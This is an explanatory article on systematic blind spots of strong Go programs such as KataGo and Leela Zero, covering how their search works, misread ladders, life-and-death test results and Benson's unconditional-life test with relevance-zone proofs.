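# Blind spots of strong Go programs: ladders, life and death, and counting errors

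## How strong Go programs choose a move, and what counts as a blind spot

Go is a board game in which two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the empty intersections of a 19×19 grid. Computers played it badly for decades. Programs had stalled around strong amateur level, and experts thought a win over a top professional was at least ten years away, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016 (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*).

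Programs have become much stronger since then, but they still misjudge some positions that an ordinary club player gets right. The known cases include chases that run across the board, groups with odd shapes, the count of points at the end of a game, and very large groups that are about to die. Most of the evidence concerns KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that many professionals use for study and anyone can download and attack.

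### The rules that matter

Players never move a stone after placing it, but they can capture their opponent's stones and remove them from the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a whole group by filling its last liberty. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

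A group can also become impossible to capture, and much of the game depends on this. An eye is an empty space that a group encloses. If a group's only eye is a single point, the opponent can fill every outside liberty and then play in the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the group. This doesn't work against a group with two separate eyes, because a stone played in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing while the other eye is open. Players call such a group alive. A group that cannot get two eyes is usually dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

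Some shapes would let the players capture and recapture a single stone for ever. This is a ko, and the rules forbid taking the stone back at once. The player who wants it back has to play elsewhere first, ideally with a threat so big that the opponent must answer. A fight in one corner can therefore depend on which threats exist in the opposite corner. Most rulesets also have a superko rule, which Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, describe as a ban on repeating any earlier state of the board. (In one version of the rule, a repetition counts only if the same player is to move.)

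The game ends when both players pass in succession. Under area scoring, players get a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that only they surround. White gets extra points, called komi, for moving second. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives 7.5 as the typical value; the half point rules out draws.

### Network, search and self-play

Since Alan Turing's proposal of 1952, game programs have combined a search that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores the positions the search reaches. In Go, strong programs now get these scores from a neural network that has learned from the program's own games. DeepMind published this method in 2017 as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Leela Zero (a volunteer project), ELF OpenGo (from Facebook) and KataGo all follow it. They differ mostly in how much computing their training took. By Wu's figures,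 ELF OpenGo took about 74 GPU-years to train, and KataGo surpassed it after about 1.4 GPU-years.

The network takes a board position and produces two main outputs. The part called the policy network gives every legal move a prior probability, a first guess at how likely the move is to be good. The value network estimates the chance of winning. Wu's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer updates every point of the board from the points close to it. Information takes many layers to cross the board this way, so Wu added "global pooling" layers, which compute averages and maxima over the whole board and pass them to every point. Names such as b40c256 give the size of a KataGo network, here 40 blocks of layers and 256 channels, which are the numbers the network keeps for each point.

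The program could simply play the move with the highest prior. This is what researchers mean by playing "without search". Normally it builds a tree of possible continuations instead, one visit at a time. A visit starts at the current position and walks down the tree, and at each position it follows the move with the largest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average evaluation of all the positions searched so far below that move, from the point of view of the player to move. P is the move's prior from the policy network. N is the total number of visits through all the moves available at this position, n is the number through this particular move, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores (Wu used 1.1). When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the search adds it, the network evaluates it, and the result is included in the averages of all the positions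 above it. Then the next visit begins.

So Q pulls the search towards moves that have done well, and the other term pulls it towards moves with a good prior and few visits. The formula only determines where the search looks next. When the search ends, the program plays, roughly speaking, the move with the most visits.

A low prior can keep the search from trying a move for thousands of visits. Suppose one move has a prior of 60% and has taken nearly all the visits so far. An unvisited move has no average yet, so KataGo gives it a provisional Q somewhat below that of the position it is played from. In Wu's settings, this reduction approaches 0.2 once the search has tried most of the plausible moves. A move with a prior of 1% then gets its first visit after about 440 visits, and a move with a prior of 0.1% after about 34,000.

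Even if the search visits a move once, the value network may underrate the resulting position. The move's Q then stays low, and the search rarely returns to it. The search can therefore miss a strong move because of a tiny prior or a wrong evaluation, and a shape that was rare or absent in the network's training can easily cause both.

Training is meant to close such gaps. The program starts from random play and plays many games against itself. Training pushes the policy network towards the visit counts from the search and the value network towards the actual result of the game. Since the search usually picks better moves than the policy network alone, the policy improves and gives the next search better priors. In Wu's main run, the program did a full search on only a quarter of its turns, with 600 visits at first and 1,000 later, and a much shorter search on the rest. This balanced the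 many finished games needed to train the value network against the deep searches needed to train the policy network.

The obvious weakness of this loop is that the policy never learns a move that the search never tries. To counter this, AlphaZero adds random noise during training, which makes up a quarter of each move's prior at the root of the search tree. Wu found this insufficient because a poor first evaluation could stop the search from returning to a good move that the noise had turned up. KataGo's training therefore forces at least √(2·P·N) visits to every root move that has received any, where P is the move's prior and N is the total number of visits at the root. This probably recovers many surprising moves, but only in the kinds of positions that self-play reaches.

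### How strong the programs are

KataGo needs very little search to be far stronger than any human in ordinary games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) estimated the strength of the best KataGo network of mid-2022 in two ways. The first estimate uses the Go server KGS, where accounts running a slightly earlier network without any search ranked alongside top-100 European players. The second starts from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and uses matches between programs to place KataGo on the rating scale that goratings.org uses for professionals. On that scale, a 400-point lead means winning about ten games out of eleven.

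| Player | Visits per move | Estimated rating | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo b40c256, June 2022 | no search | 2738 (weak professional) | Wang and colleagues |
| the same network | 8 | 3063 (top 500 in the world) | Wang and colleagues |
| the same network | 512 | 4500 | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo b18c384, December 2023 | 64 | 3951 | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo b18c384, May 2024 | 64 | 3967 | Tseng and colleagues |
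| Highest human rating up to May 2024 | | 3877 | Tseng and colleagues |

Wang and colleagues estimate that the 2022 network is stronger than any human when it uses more than 128 visits per move. For the networks of December 2023 and May 2024, Tseng and colleagues use a threshold of 64 visits. Both numbers are extrapolations based on the assumption that rating differences add up along a chain of opponents. That assumption is reasonable for normal games, but it doesn't establish how well the same program does against an opponent who plays very strangely.

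A match in Seoul in July 2026 gives more direct evidence. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, each with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin had asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Shin won the series 2–1, losing the first game and winning the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

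The result was a surprise because some analysts had suggested beforehand that even six stones might be needed, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo was not short of computing time. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that it examined 26,000 variations in the 20 seconds it had for a move. If a variation is roughly a visit, this is about 400 times the threshold of Tseng and colleagues.

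The match is consistent with the ratings. A player who loses 97 even games out of 100 may lose many of them by a modest margin, which an 18-point start can cover. The accounts of the games do not suggest that Shin used a trick. Shin followed a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, won a fight in the centre, and concentrated on territory in the last game. Shin also doubted being able to repeat the result consistently.

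KataGo keeps changing. The current release is 1.18.2, from 30 August 2026. In April 2026 KataGo's training site added b40c768nbt, a large network of the older family, which then became its strongest network with a settled rating. The site warns that its ratings may be a little high because the networks only play each other. That summer the project released networks based on the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT. AI Sensei, a game-analysis service that runs KataGo, promises in its notice *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* that analysis will be significantly stronger for the same number of visits, with "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but gives no figures. The networks that Wang, Tseng and their colleagues attacked date from between June 2022 and May 2024, so results on them may not carry over to the transformers.

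### What counts as a blind spot

Every imperfect player makes mistakes, so a mistake alone is not a blind spot. In the first game in Seoul, for example, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner, and Shin judged afterwards that it may have lost about one point. Wang and colleagues note that the best programs still fall some way short of perfect play, and that correcting errors of this kind may depend more on building a stronger player than on making it more robust.

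A blind spot is a systematic misjudgement of a recognisable class of positions that much more search does not reliably correct. It matters that the error is systematic partly because Q, in the search formula, is an average of many evaluations. If the value network overrates one position but gets its neighbours about right, the error soon averages out, and a few hundred more visits will usually correct the move. But if the network scores a certain kind of doomed group as safe wherever it appears, every evaluation below the move is biased the same way, and a thousand visits give much the same wrong average as ten.

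The error disappears only once the search reaches positions where the group has been removed from the board. The search is unlikely to reach them, because the same network gives the opponent's killing moves low priors and poor values.

The thresholds above give a scale for "much more" search. If 64 or 128 visits are enough to beat the best humans, a program that still makes the same error at several thousand visits is already far stronger than any person.

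A blind spot is harder to distinguish from a correct plan that is too long for the search. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand in which Black has several disconnected columns of stones and wins by following one rule: if White plays between two of the columns, connect them; otherwise connect any other two. A person can state and follow this rule, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost as Black 40% of the time. The researchers conjecture that KataGo fails because the task is long and one missed reply loses the game. If they are right, the failure comes from limited search depth, and the network need not be misjudging any particular shape. The two kinds of failure can look alike in practice, and a large enough search would eventually correct either, so the difference is partly one of degree.

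Perfect play on a full-sized board is unknown, so a more practical test of a program is whether an amateur would have done better. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if there is never a moment when an all-knowing observer could hand the decision to a person of ordinary skill, who has no hindsight, and consistently get a substantially better result.

The person must also improve the result on purpose. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead. This wastes moves but can block an attack by accident, and the researchers do not want to count that as skill. None of the programs they tested met even the weakest version of this standard. The standard is broader than the definition of a blind spot because it also covers blunders that more search would remove.

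Blind spots also differ in how much harm they do. Wang and colleagues, drawing largely on discussions with Wu, reviewed the known weaknesses of Go programs and identified three features that make a weakness serious. It persists under very heavy search, it consistently produces an advantage big enough to win the game, and it doesn't depend on an exact position or sequence of moves, so an opponent can bring it about repeatedly. In their view, only the misjudgement of ring-shaped groups, whose stones form a loop around other stones, has all three features.

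The rest of their list is milder. In mirror Go, one player copies the other's moves on the opposite side of the board. This occasionally beats a program, but games are long enough that an ordinary good move tends to break the symmetry by accident. The opening known as Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger has variations in which a player who misses one odd-looking move falls behind. These variations depend on exact sequences, and Wu dealt with the problem in KataGo by adding a large collection of them to the training. Other programs still play some of the variations badly. Ladders, the zigzag chases that are often the first tactic a beginner learns, are a more persistent problem. Programs without special help still misread them at thousands of visits per move.

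## Ladders: reading a forced chase across the board

A ladder starts when a player puts a stone in atari and every escape move leaves the running group with only two liberties. The attacker fills one, which puts the group in atari again. The chase zigzags across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured, or meets a stone that changes the result. According to a Go proverb, people who don't know ladders shouldn't play Go.

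### One ladder, with and without a breaker

The diagram shows the lower left corner of a board that xela used to test Leela Zero in *How LZ reads out ladders*. X stands for Black and O for White. The numbers give the order of the moves, and White plays the odd ones.

```
   A B C D E F G H J K
 8 . . . . . . . . . .
 7 . . . . . . 7 . . .
 6 . . . . . 3 6 8 9 .
 5 . . X O O 2 4 5 . .
 4 . . X X O X 1 . . .
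 3 . . . O X O . . . .
 2 . . . X X O . . . .
 1 . . . . . . . . . .
```

The black stone at F4 has two liberties. White starts by filling G4, and Black runs to F5, which leaves the group with two liberties, F6 and G5. White has to fill F6, because if White played G5, Black could go to F6, have three liberties and escape. After White F6, Black can only go to G5, and the group is back to two liberties. White fills H5 and Black goes to G6. The four moves from White F6 to Black G6 then repeat, each time one column further right and one row higher.

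In xela's first test position, White also has stones at P17 and R16, near the upper right corner, and nothing else lies on the path. If Black keeps running, the group has 22 stones by the time it reaches Q15, and White captures them all. So White should start this ladder, and Black should give up the one stone and play elsewhere.

In the second position, the stones near that corner are black, at Q16 and R17. The first 41 moves of the chase would be the same. With move 42, Black reaches Q15, connects to the stone at Q16, and has four liberties. The stone at Q16 also occupies the point White needed for the next atari. White has captured nothing and is left with two long rows of weak stones, which Black can often attack two at a time. Starting the ladder was a serious mistake because of the stone at Q16, which is called a ladder breaker.

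A forty-move ladder is long but leaves almost nothing to choose along the way, so it is well suited to how people read. Bill Spight, a contributor to MikeKyle's forum thread *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, points out that people can hold very little in memory while they calculate, so they tend to follow one line a long way down.

Many players judge a ladder by looking along a band six diagonals wide instead of reading the moves. The chased stones fill the middle two diagonals, and the attacker's stones fill one more on each side. A defender's stone on either outermost diagonal can also matter, because it takes a liberty from the attacker's wall. If the first stone in the band belongs to the chased side, the ladder usually fails; otherwise it usually works. John Fairbairn calls this the "rule of six" in the same thread and says that humans use it for most ladders, though another contributor,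 a British 4 dan, had never heard of it. The rule becomes unreliable when several stones lie in the band.

### Why the chase is hard for a network and a search

David Wu has described two difficulties with ladders. The network must learn that a distant stone, with only empty points in between, can decide a fight in a corner. The search also has to solve the same ladder again in every variation where it comes up.

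Distance is a problem because information spreads slowly through a convolutional network. Each block of Leela Zero's network contains two convolutions, which together carry information at most two points. The breaker at Q16 is twelve rows above G4, so it takes about six blocks to affect anything the network computes at G4. A five-block network can connect the two only in its last layer, where a single weighted sum over the whole board produces the priors.

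More blocks remove that limit, but the network still has to learn the rule. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, suspect that convolutional networks have the wrong inductive bias for ladders, meaning that their structure makes other kinds of pattern much easier to learn. They think the network memorises particular situations instead. Facebook AI Research (2019) says that each extra length of ladder probably needs extra training, because the network doesn't learn the general pattern.

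A person reads a ladder once and checks it again only when a new stone might affect it. Leela Zero's search doesn't carry the answer from one variation to another, so even after solving a ladder correctly, it may have to solve the same ladder again in hundreds of other variations. Each visit adds one position to the tree, so reading the ladder above to its end takes more than forty visits, even if every visit follows it. A ladder already on the board will often get that many, but the search can't finish reading one that would begin ten moves into a variation with thirty visits.

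In practice, many visits leave the ladder's main line. Facebook AI Research explains this with a product of probabilities. Even if each correct move is likely, the whole sequence is not. With a 95% chance of the right move at each of 40 steps, the chance of getting all 40 right is about 13%. This is a rough model, since the search chooses moves by a formula, not at random. But visits to side branches don't extend the ladder, and a small bias in the priors can leave the main line with too few visits.

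### ELF OpenGo's ladder test

Tian and colleagues measured how ladder play developed over a whole training run. They collected 100 games with ladders from CGOS, a server where Go programs, including an early version of ELF OpenGo, played each other. From each game they took the position where the ladder was decisive and added its rotations and mirror images, for a total of 800 positions. They checked how often the network chose the mistaken move at successive stages of training.

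The error rate varied widely during training. It generally fell while the learning rate (the size of the training steps) stayed fixed, rose after each cut in the learning rate, and then fell again. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 visits per move generally helped, but the program still made mistakes at the end of training, after about 20 million self-play games. The paper plots the error rate but gives no single figure for the final network. Because the researchers picked the games for their ladders, the plot also doesn't measure how often ELF OpenGo would make these mistakes in an ordinary game.

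The network's agreement with the moves of human professionals levelled off at about 46% after less than a tenth of the training, but its ladder mistakes continued to the end. DeepMind had seen something similar with AlphaGo Zero, which learned ladders late.

The program lost none of its 20 games against professionals to these errors. Even with about 80,000 visits per move, its estimate of its own chances dropped suddenly in some games, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign of weaknesses such as ladders. Each time, the professionals gained an advantage but lost it over the rest of the game, because the program plays everything else so well that an opponent needs more than one ladder mistake to beat it.

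### Seven Leela Zero networks on the same ladder

xela's tests show more of the mechanism. They cover seven networks from different stages of Leela Zero's training, each with 2,000 visits per position. The table gives the prior for White's move at G4, which starts the ladder, and then the move that each network chose when the ladder was broken.

| Network | Blocks | Prior of G4, ladder works | Prior of G4, ladder broken | Choice when broken |
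| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LZ-45 | 5 | 28% | 29% | C3 |
| LZ-57 | 5 | 54% | 57% | C3 |
| LZ-91 | 6 | 53% | 54% | C6 |
| LZ-116 | 10 | 50% | 47% | G4 (mistake) |
| LZ-157 | 15 | 88% | 93% | G4 (mistake) |
| LZ-173 | 20 | 78% | 82% | G4 (mistake) |
| LZ-258 | 40 | 97% | 3% | H3 |

The priors of the first six networks hardly change depending on whether the ladder works, and LZ-157 even gives G4 a slightly higher prior when it is a blunder. Only the 40-block network distinguishes the two positions before any search.

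Oddly, the three smallest networks avoid the blunder and the three middle ones don't. LZ-45's success is weak evidence that it can read ladders, because it also plays C3 when the ladder works and C3 is wrong. It often gives atari from the wrong side and lets the group escape. When xela ran it for a million visits on the working ladder, 967,909 went to C3 and only 13,831 to G4. LZ-57 and LZ-91 do better because their priors give other moves enough probability for the search to read the ladder to the end and find out whether it works.

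After White's G4 in the broken position, LZ-116's search mostly explores Black moves elsewhere. Running to F5 has a prior of only 6%, behind two corner invasions at 40% and 31%, and gets 34 visits. Those visits follow the ladder to about the middle of the board. There the value network gives White a 79% chance of winning, although Black is going to escape, and the search drops the line because it looks bad for Black. The breaker is then only seven rows away, well within the reach of ten blocks, so distance alone can't explain the error. Information about the breaker could have reached the ladder, but the network had not learned to use it.

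The value network can be wrong even one move before the capture. In the working ladder, LZ-91 reached a position where White could capture all 22 stones on the next move. Before any further search, it still estimated Black's chance of winning at 69%. After four visits, the estimate fell to 17%.

xela wondered whether a bigger network solves the problem. Uberdude, the 4 dan from the other thread, objected that LZ-258 might just have learned that a black stone in the upper right is good for Black when a ladder comes from the lower left. He suggested testing this by moving the stone one point at a time until it no longer breaks the ladder.

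Another member, Dave Sigaty, then found a position in which a later network, LZ-266, fails badly. White has started the working ladder, and Black plays a breaker at P15, in the middle of White's upper right stones. Leela Zero answered at Q14, a local move that leaves the ladder broken. Sigaty left the program running, but after 1.3 million visits it still chose Q14 and had searched Black's escape from the ladder only three times. When he played the escaping move on the board, White's estimated chances fell within 2,000 visits. A 15-block KataGo network in version 1.3.3 handled the same position within 252 visits.

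This is a very clear blind spot because the search could work out the ladder once somebody pointed to it, but the priors kept the search from reaching it.

### Why self-play was slow to correct it

In January 2018, Uberdude reported in *Leela Zero Stuck* that Leela Zero had got into ladder trouble in a game against a human. Spight's explanation was that two players with the same blind spot have trouble teaching each other to overcome it. If neither copy of the network can predict whether a ladder works, they may rarely play it out, so their games contain few examples of how it ends.

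A contributor called kwhyte suggested why the early networks might lean towards assuming that ladders work. Trying to escape a ladder that works is a far worse mistake than chasing in one that fails, because every step adds stones to the eventual capture. A network that can't tell the two apart may therefore learn first to treat all long ladders as working. The priors of LZ-157 and LZ-173 fit this explanation well.

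But programs don't all err in the same direction. Uberdude remembered that, around the time of LZ-157, Leela Zero tended to assume that ladders work while ELF OpenGo tended to assume that they don't. In MikeKyle's thread, a player called moha blames part of Leela Zero's habit on how the project tested new networks. It abandoned a test match early if the first results were lopsided, and games with early ladders finish quickly, so quick wins counted for more than slow ones. moha also recalls a period when Leela Zero's preference swung back and forth, perhaps depending on whether the latest training games contained more ladder wins or ladder losses. These are forum members' recollections and guesses, although the swings resemble those in ELF OpenGo's curve.

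Assuming that every ladder works can be a reasonable default when a search can check it. The prior leads the search to explore the ladder, and the search rejects it if it fails. Ladders deep inside a variation get too few visits for this check, so the method is unreliable there.

### A ladder signal inside Leela Zero

Researchers have since examined how the strongest Leela Zero network, which has 40 blocks, judges ladders without any search. They built 50 pairs of boards, each pair showing the same ladder with and without a breaker, which partly answers Uberdude's objection. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the prior of the move that continues the chase was 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so this network does respond to the breaker itself.

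To find where the response comes from, the researchers ran the network on the board without a breaker but swapped in some of the internal numbers from the board with one. If L is the logarithm of the ladder move's prior, the effect of a swap is

(L after the swap − L without breaker) / (L with breaker − L without breaker)

An effect of 0% means the swap changed nothing, and 100% means the network treats the open path exactly as if the breaker were there.

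Swapping one channel, number 118, in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, compared with 15.7% for the next most important channel. The channel has one number per board point in each block, so the swap replaced 5 × 19 × 19 = 1,805 of the roughly 3.7 million numbers in the network's 40 blocks. The signal forms about as early as it can. On one of the example boards, the breaker's influence needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder, and the two versions of channel 118 clearly differ by the fifth.

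Channel 118 seems to encode something about what lies along the diagonal, but it does not detect ladders as such. When the researchers moved a stone so that there was no ladder, the channel hardly changed, while the priors changed completely. Later blocks seem to combine the channel's output with other information spread widely through the network. Years earlier, moha had guessed at a mechanism of this kind, a comparison of the nearest white and black stones along neighbouring diagonals.

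This looks more like a rule than the memorising that Tian and colleagues suspected, but the rule is patchy. Channel 118 handles ladders in one of the four diagonal directions, and the other three seem to have their own channels, so the network learned the same idea four times. It also judged ladders much less well when the chase had already run for a shorter or longer stretch than usual, and the researchers ended up using only two starting lengths. They attribute this weakness to the training data, in which long ladders hardly appear because good players rarely play them out. Facebook's remark that each length has to be learned separately was probably too strong for this network, but it fits the trouble with unusual lengths.

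### KataGo's ladder reader and its price

KataGo avoids most of this by reading ladders with a hand-coded routine and passing the results to the network as part of its input. Wu defines a ladder for this purpose as a capture by consecutive inescapable ataris. One input channel marks the stones that a ladder can capture now, two mark those that a ladder could have captured one and two turns earlier, and a fourth marks the moves that catch the opponent in a ladder.

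This deals with both difficulties. The answer appears at the chased stones themselves, so nothing has to cross the board inside the network. And the routine supplies a fresh answer for every position that the network evaluates, so a ladder deep in a variation no longer needs forty visits of its own. Ordinary code can do this cheaply because a ladder has so few branches. (KataGo's input also includes the liberties of groups, but Wu found that this doesn't help much with ladders, where the groups are small.)

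The original AlphaGo already had two ladder inputs. DeepMind dropped them for AlphaGo Zero to show that a program could reach top strength without hand-made features, and Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo also left them out. Some people in MikeKyle's thread doubted that bringing ladder code back would be worthwhile, since the program would have to run it at every atari in the search, and more visits might be a better use of the time.

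Wu's own experiments suggest that some help of this kind is useful, but they don't show how much the ladder channels contribute. In one shortened training run, Wu removed all the game-specific inputs together, along with two small optimisations for the end of the game. The resulting network was about 160 rating points weaker than the main run after the same amount of computing, and the main run had reached that level with about two thirds as much.

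The repair seems to have worked for ordinary ladders. Wu reported that, as far as he could tell, a network with this input never gets common ladders wrong, and that it is also good at evaluating tactics that depend on ladders. He had no test set like Tian and colleagues' to measure its accuracy.

The weakness appears in positions where a player should chase along a ladder that doesn't work. Each atari forces a reply, and the attacker's stones can pile up next to another enemy group on the far side of the board, so that group dies even though the chased stones escape. Such a chase decided a famous game of Lee Sedol's and a game played by FineArt, a Chinese program.

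Wu found that the ladder input makes a network worse at these positions. A network whose input already marks the ladder as failing is less likely to search the chase, and the gain appears only at the end of it. A network without the input has to search the ladder to find out whether it works, and may come across the gain on the way. Wu judged that normal ladders are at least a hundred times as common as these exceptions, and accepted more errors in the exceptions to make errors in normal ladders very rare, while hoping for a method that would handle both. That seems the right choice for playing strength.

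### A losing move after half a million visits

The routine is narrow in scope, and programs can still go wrong when a ladder depends on other tactics. *KataGo Ladder Blindness* (sunshower, 2021), posted in December 2021, shows a position from a game between KataGo and Leela Zero. KataGo, playing Black, chose a move that relied on a ladder several moves later, and the ladder didn't work. The highest-rated 40-block network of the time, b40c256-s1049, still suggested the losing move after more than 500,000 visits, thousands of times the estimated threshold for superhuman play.

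sunshower had first met the position around June and had waited to see whether training would correct it. Six months later it hadn't. Strangely, an older network had no trouble at all with this ladder: b40c256x2-s509, the last one from before KataGo began to train on volunteers' computers. sunshower asked whether continued training might introduce new blind spots.

Wu replied that the position contained "a deep ladder breaker tactic" and called KataGo's error "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". He offered to see whether the position could serve as a training example, a fix he has used for other positions.

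This case meets only part of the definition of a blind spot. Half a million visits is certainly "much more search", but a blind spot also needs a recognisable class of positions, and this is a single position with a complicated tactic at the end of a variation. Nobody showed that KataGo fails on similar positions. Wu's description seems fair on this evidence, and the error differs from that of Leela Zero, which failed on a plain ladder. The older network's success is harder to dismiss because it shows that a network can get stronger overall and still stop finding the right answer to a particular ladder, as the curve in Tian and colleagues' test would also suggest.

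### Transformers, and the networks of 2026

Another repair is to change the network so that distant points can affect each other directly. In a transformer block, each point can draw on information from every other point in a single step. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared two ten-block networks, one with only convolutional blocks and the other with seven convolutional and three transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games by strong human players on the Tygem server.

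The researchers then froze the networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether the chased stones in a ladder would escape. Since the rest of the network couldn't change, the extra output could only use information that was already there. They trained it on 1,655,000 ladders from the human games, half of which ended in escape. On a separate set of 166,500 ladders, the convolutional network was right 59.15% of the time and the mixed network 80.01%.

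Answering "captured" every time would score 50%, so the convolutional network had learned very little, although the scoring was a bit harsh because it counted an undecided output as an error. Ten blocks can carry information across the whole board, so this result is more evidence that reach alone is not enough. The transformer blocks helped a lot, but the mixed network was still wrong on one ladder in five. Both networks were small and learned from human games, in which players seldom play out a losing ladder, and the test allowed no search. Neither figure measures how often a full program would lose a ladder.

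There don't seem to be any published ladder tests of KataGo's own transformers, which are much stronger and have had far more training. Simple ladders would reveal little about any network that receives the answer in its input. Better tests would be the 2021 position and Lee Sedol's broken ladder, both of which require more than knowing whether the ladder works.

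## Life-and-death problems with rare shapes

Unlike a ladder, most fights over the life of a group branch at every move. KataGo has a dedicated reader for ladders but not for these fights, so it must rely on its network and search. That usually works, because most groups in real games live or die in familiar ways. Composed problems are harder because their answers often depend on shapes that rarely come up in play.

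### A local question in a whole-board game

In a life-and-death problem, or tsumego, the player must find a move that saves or kills a group of stones, and nothing else on the board matters. KataGo chooses moves to win the whole game and, secondarily, to win it by more points. It may therefore leave a corner group alive when it could kill it, if another move is worth more or the game is already decided.

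An Australian 3 dan tested how much this matters in the forum thread *Asking KataGo to solve tsumego* (2022). The tester took a problem in which Black has to kill a group in the upper left corner and built three full boards around it. On the first, Black won the game only by killing the group. On the second, Black was winning anyway, and on the third, Black was losing even after the kill. KataGo 1.3.2, with an old 20-block network, quickly solved the problem on the first board. On the other two, it had a lot of trouble finding the key move and preferred to capture three stones, which lets the rest of the group live.

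The search formula may explain this. If Black wins after almost every continuation, the candidate moves have nearly equal Q values, so visits mostly follow the priors, and an odd-looking key move gets few visits. KataGo also takes the score into account, which should reduce this effect but evidently didn't remove it here.

Context was only part of the explanation. Another forum member kept KataGo from playing outside the corner for 20 moves. A 40-block network then found the solution quickly, but a 20-block network still got it wrong.

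In August 2026, Bai, Ma and colleagues published a much larger test in *TsuGO*. They built the problems to study how language models search, and used KataGo for comparison. They ran KataGo version 1.16.4 with an 18-block network at 200 visits per problem, about three times the estimated number needed for superhuman play. The complete KataGo runs cover 300 problems, 100 at each level. In one condition KataGo had to choose its first move from four nearby points, and in the other it could play anywhere.

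| Level | Approximate human rank | Average length of solution | Correct, four options | Correct, whole board |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 15 to 11 kyu (weak amateur) | 2.8 moves | 97% | 49% |
| Medium | 3 kyu and above | 6.6 moves | 75% | 46% |
| Hard | 5 to 6 dan (strong amateur) | 11.9 moves | 58% | 43% |

The scores in the last column are far lower than one would expect from a superhuman program, since weak amateurs should solve most of the easy problems. Most of KataGo's errors on those problems are probably decisions to play elsewhere on the board, which Bai and colleagues counted as wrong even if the move was the best in the game. If KataGo were misreading the corner, one would expect its score to drop steeply as the problems get harder, but it hardly falls.

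The column with four options is closer to a test of reading. Guessing would score a little over 25%, and a search without a neural network scored between 22% and 33%. KataGo scored 58% on the hard problems, which is far better than either. Some of its mistakes may come from games that were already won or lost, as in the Australian test, because KataGo was still judging the whole board. The number of visits was also small for a twelve-move problem.

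So KataGo may well have misread some of the positions, but the test doesn't show how many, or whether it would still misread them with 20,000 visits. The test also used one of KataGo's smaller convolutional networks. A test of the 2026 transformers with the score balanced, so that the group's fate decided each game, would be much more informative.

### What it takes to prove that a group lives

KataGo's answer to a problem is always an estimate rather than a proof. According to the notes to KataGo's opening books, even if all the main lines in the 7×7 book happened to be perfect, they would not prove anything, because the book leaves out nearly every position.

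A proof that a group lives is a solution tree in which every branch ends with the group safe. The tree needs only one good move for each position where the defender is to move, but it must include every legal move for each position where the attacker is to move.

If the attacker has 300 legal moves at each of five turns, such a tree has about 2.4 trillion branches, nearly all of them involving pointless moves far from the group. A proof also needs an exact test of when a group is safe, because otherwise the branches would never end.

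David Benson published such a test in 1976. It finds groups that are unconditionally alive, meaning that the opponent can't capture them even if their owner passes for the rest of the game. For White's stones, the test starts with all the white groups and all the regions that they enclose. It treats a region as vital to a group if every empty point in the region is a liberty of that group. Then it repeats two steps until nothing changes:

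1. Discard every group that has fewer than two vital regions.
2. Discard every region that has a discarded group on its border.

The groups that remain are unconditionally alive. Their vital regions protect them in the same way as two eyes.

The diagram below shows the lower right corner of a 7×7 board and follows an example in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2021). O is White, dots are empty points, and question marks are points that turn out not to matter.

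```
   C D E F G
 4 ? ? ? ? ?
 3 ? ? O O O
 2 ? O . . O
 1 ? . O O .
```

White has three groups here: the single stone at D2, the pair at E1 and F1, and the four stones from E3 round to G2. Suppose Black's stones surround the corner. The region of E2 and F2 is not vital to D2, because F2 is not a liberty of D2. No other region could be vital to D2, so the test discards that stone, and then the region of E2 and F2, which D2 helps to enclose. The other two groups now have only one vital region, G1, so the test discards them as well, and White has no unconditionally alive stones yet.

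If White plays E2, all the white stones join into one group. F2 and G1 become separate single-point regions, both vital to that group, so White is unconditionally alive.

Benson's test doesn't recognise groups that survive through a ko or in a seki, a standoff in which neither side can attack without losing its own stones. Shih and colleagues therefore chose problems in which a group can live without a ko or seki. In all their full-board problems, the player has to make a group live, so their results don't measure how well a program finds killing moves.

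### How a relevance zone shrinks the proof

When Black moves first in the same corner, Shih and colleagues' relevance-zone search avoids examining every Black move on the board.

Suppose the search tries Black D1 first. White answers at E2, and Benson's test confirms that White is alive. The search records the white stones and their two eyes, ten points in all, as the relevance zone, the set of points on which this result depends. D1 is outside the zone, so Black's move there made no difference, and White could have answered any other move outside the zone with E2 too. The search therefore doesn't need to try those moves separately.

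Black can still try the three empty points inside the zone, E2, F2 and G1. G1 is illegal because a stone there would have no liberties. If Black plays E2, White plays D1. This leaves White with two groups, but they share two vital regions, one of which contains the black stone, so they are alive. This time the zone includes D1. If Black plays F2, White can capture the stone by playing E2. Black has no other moves to try, so White lives.

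The search then combines the zones of these variations into one eleven-point zone for the starting position. White lives in every position where those eleven points have the same contents and Black is to move, regardless of the rest of the board.

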